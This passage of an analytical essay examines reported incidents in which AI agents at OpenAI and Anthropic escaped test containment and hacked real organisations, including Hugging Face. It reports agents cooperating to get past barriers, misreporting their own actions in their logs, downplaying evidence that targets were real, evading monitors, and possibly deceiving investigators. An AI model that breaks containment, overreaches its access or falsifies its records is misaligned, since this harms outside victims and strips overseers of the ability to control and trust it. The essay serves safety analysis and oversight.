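Preventable error seems the best explanation of why the activity lasted so long, and poor communication made the error easier to repeat. OpenAI's responders didn't need hindsight to avoid it. Before Three Mile Island, nobody picked out the important warning from thousands of reports, but these responders had picked out the right alert, investigated it and found its source. They could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by stopping the test, even without foreseeing what the agents would do next.

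### How much capability mattered

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks companies that focus only on securing their test environments are fighting a "losing battle". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives stay the same, will look as hard as they can for gaps. Cotra wants research and minimum standards that leave models with no motive to cheat, and rules that apply equally to every company.

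The outcome of the July repair supports Cotra's view. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about, but agents got past the rebuilt service in less than two days through flaws unknown to both OpenAI and the service's developer. METR also found that the agents together reached goals that none could have reached alone. A defence that is strong enough against one agent may therefore be too weak against a thousand equally skilled agents that share what they find.

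OpenAI says the test left out safeguards that it uses in its products. It ran its automatic reviewer on records of the attack and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested. When OpenAI gave the models ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitors of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

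The claim about the monitors is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from the attack, and a monitor adjusted to recognise a known incident should do well on that incident. Anthropic ran a similar test on incidents involving its own models, with mixed results. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But one of its monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that the real internet was a simulation. The monitor treated this as true and judged that nobody was being harmed.

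Cotra's warning and OpenAI's results are compatible, because the warning is about barriers alone and the results are about barriers combined with monitors and better-behaved models. Neither measures how well monitors would work against a more capable model, so the incident cannot show whether the combination would hold for longer than barriers alone.

Persistence and teamwork may have mattered more than model size, which suggests that these are abilities to watch, although two models are too few to be sure. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also in the test, but the research model did most of the damage. METR reports that OpenAI called the research model "highly-persistent". Agents that had more room to reason were also more likely to join the message board.

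Some of Anthropic's models needed no unusual skill to get out of their test environments, because someone had left them open. Newer models were not always more likely to act harmfully. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

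### More incidents, and a count of 44

Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI's announcement. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

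At first Anthropic called this mainly an operational failure. In September it withdrew that judgment and concluded that the models had been reckless and had played down evidence that their targets were real. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

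Before any of these disclosures, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its records. METR therefore judged that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

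METR found that about 7% of the records it evaluated from the agents in July misreported some of what the agent had done, always on a small scale. This is a more worrying kind of behaviour than METR had listed before. It also directly affects visibility, since a monitor can work perfectly and still miss the harm if the record it reads is false. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its own monitors read.

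The total of 44 cases is not evidence for or against a trend. METR chose 18 of the cases from its own tests because they seemed interesting, and left out many others from more than 100 successful cheats. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, so a company that discloses more adds more cases to the list. METR also cannot rule out worse incidents that companies missed or kept private.

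Measuring a trend in incidents requires the total number of tasks as well as the number of incidents. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks in one year and 100 million in the next, and people find 10 incidents in the first year and 40 in the second. The number of incidents quadruples, but the rate falls from 1 per million tasks to 0.4. The number can also rise because people search harder, as it did when Anthropic found its fourth incident.

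In Anthropic's July review, six of 141,006 test runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That figure can't be compared with OpenAI's, because Anthropic's models worked alone through an open connection, while OpenAI's worked together to get past a closed one. To see a trend, researchers would have to repeat the same test under the same conditions on several generations of models.

METR had foreseen at least the direction of these failures. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", where they run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not yet make them hard to shut down. METR expected these deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. This is evidence that such failures can come with warning.

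### Investigations and a delayed model

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios reported at the time that the company was also delaying the release of its next model, Astra, while it re-examined its safety practices. OpenAI says that securing and testing its research systems came at significant cost and delayed its frontier research. Shlegeris had doubted that companies would take such expensive precautions, and OpenAI took them only after its agents had attacked another company.

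ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

METR wants companies to keep a systematic record of such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

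METR's own investigation at OpenAI was much smaller, with three people on site for six days. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report notes every important removal. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents. According to Axios, one of these agents had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deceived them. This is an example of a wide capability gap in practice, because people needed help from the kind of system they were investigating.

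In a forum discussion of METR's findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that American air-accident investigators have. Anthropic's more generous agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, can be extended if both sides agree, and lets employees share confidential information.

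Governments have powers that invited researchers lack. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and Axios reports that attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European reporting rules may not cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If they don't, a company could have a serious accident with its least tested models without having to report it to the regulator.

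### Whether people act on alerts

Supporters of AI control expect a company to react strongly once it catches a model doing something harmful. OpenAI did so in late July, after its agents had harmed another company and that company had gone public and contacted the FBI. When agents broke OpenAI's rules in May and June, they did so only inside OpenAI or without anyone outside complaining. Staff saw some of these earlier violations, and the tests continued.

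The response in May and June is better evidence of whether control would work, because control is supposed to catch a model before it harms anyone outside. That response supports Kulveit's suspicion that companies do little about misconduct that causes no visible damage. Anthropic's conduct is some evidence against this suspicion. The company stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, told victims who had noticed nothing, and published its findings a week later. But it had started looking for such records because of OpenAI's public failure.

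OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that Vaughan found at NASA, because staff now need a reason to continue instead of a reason to stop. If this rule had applied on 27 June and OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, the responders would have had to pause the test, because they had already traced the alert to real activity. However, OpenAI might not have classed it as severe in June.

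The rule will also become harder to keep as OpenAI runs more agents. Suppose staff receive 20 severe alerts a week and can dismiss 90% of them within 30 minutes, so they have to pause work twice a week. With ten times as many agents and alerts, they would have to pause work 20 times a week, and managers would have a strong reason to define "severe" more narrowly. The company could show whether this is happening by publishing the number of severe alerts, the number that lead to a pause, and each change to the definition.

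OpenAI is also building software to end a test if staff do not respond to an alert, but people would still decide when to start again. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted the hacking tests after fixing the faults it understood, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the public has only the company's own account of the decision to restart and the one on 27 June.
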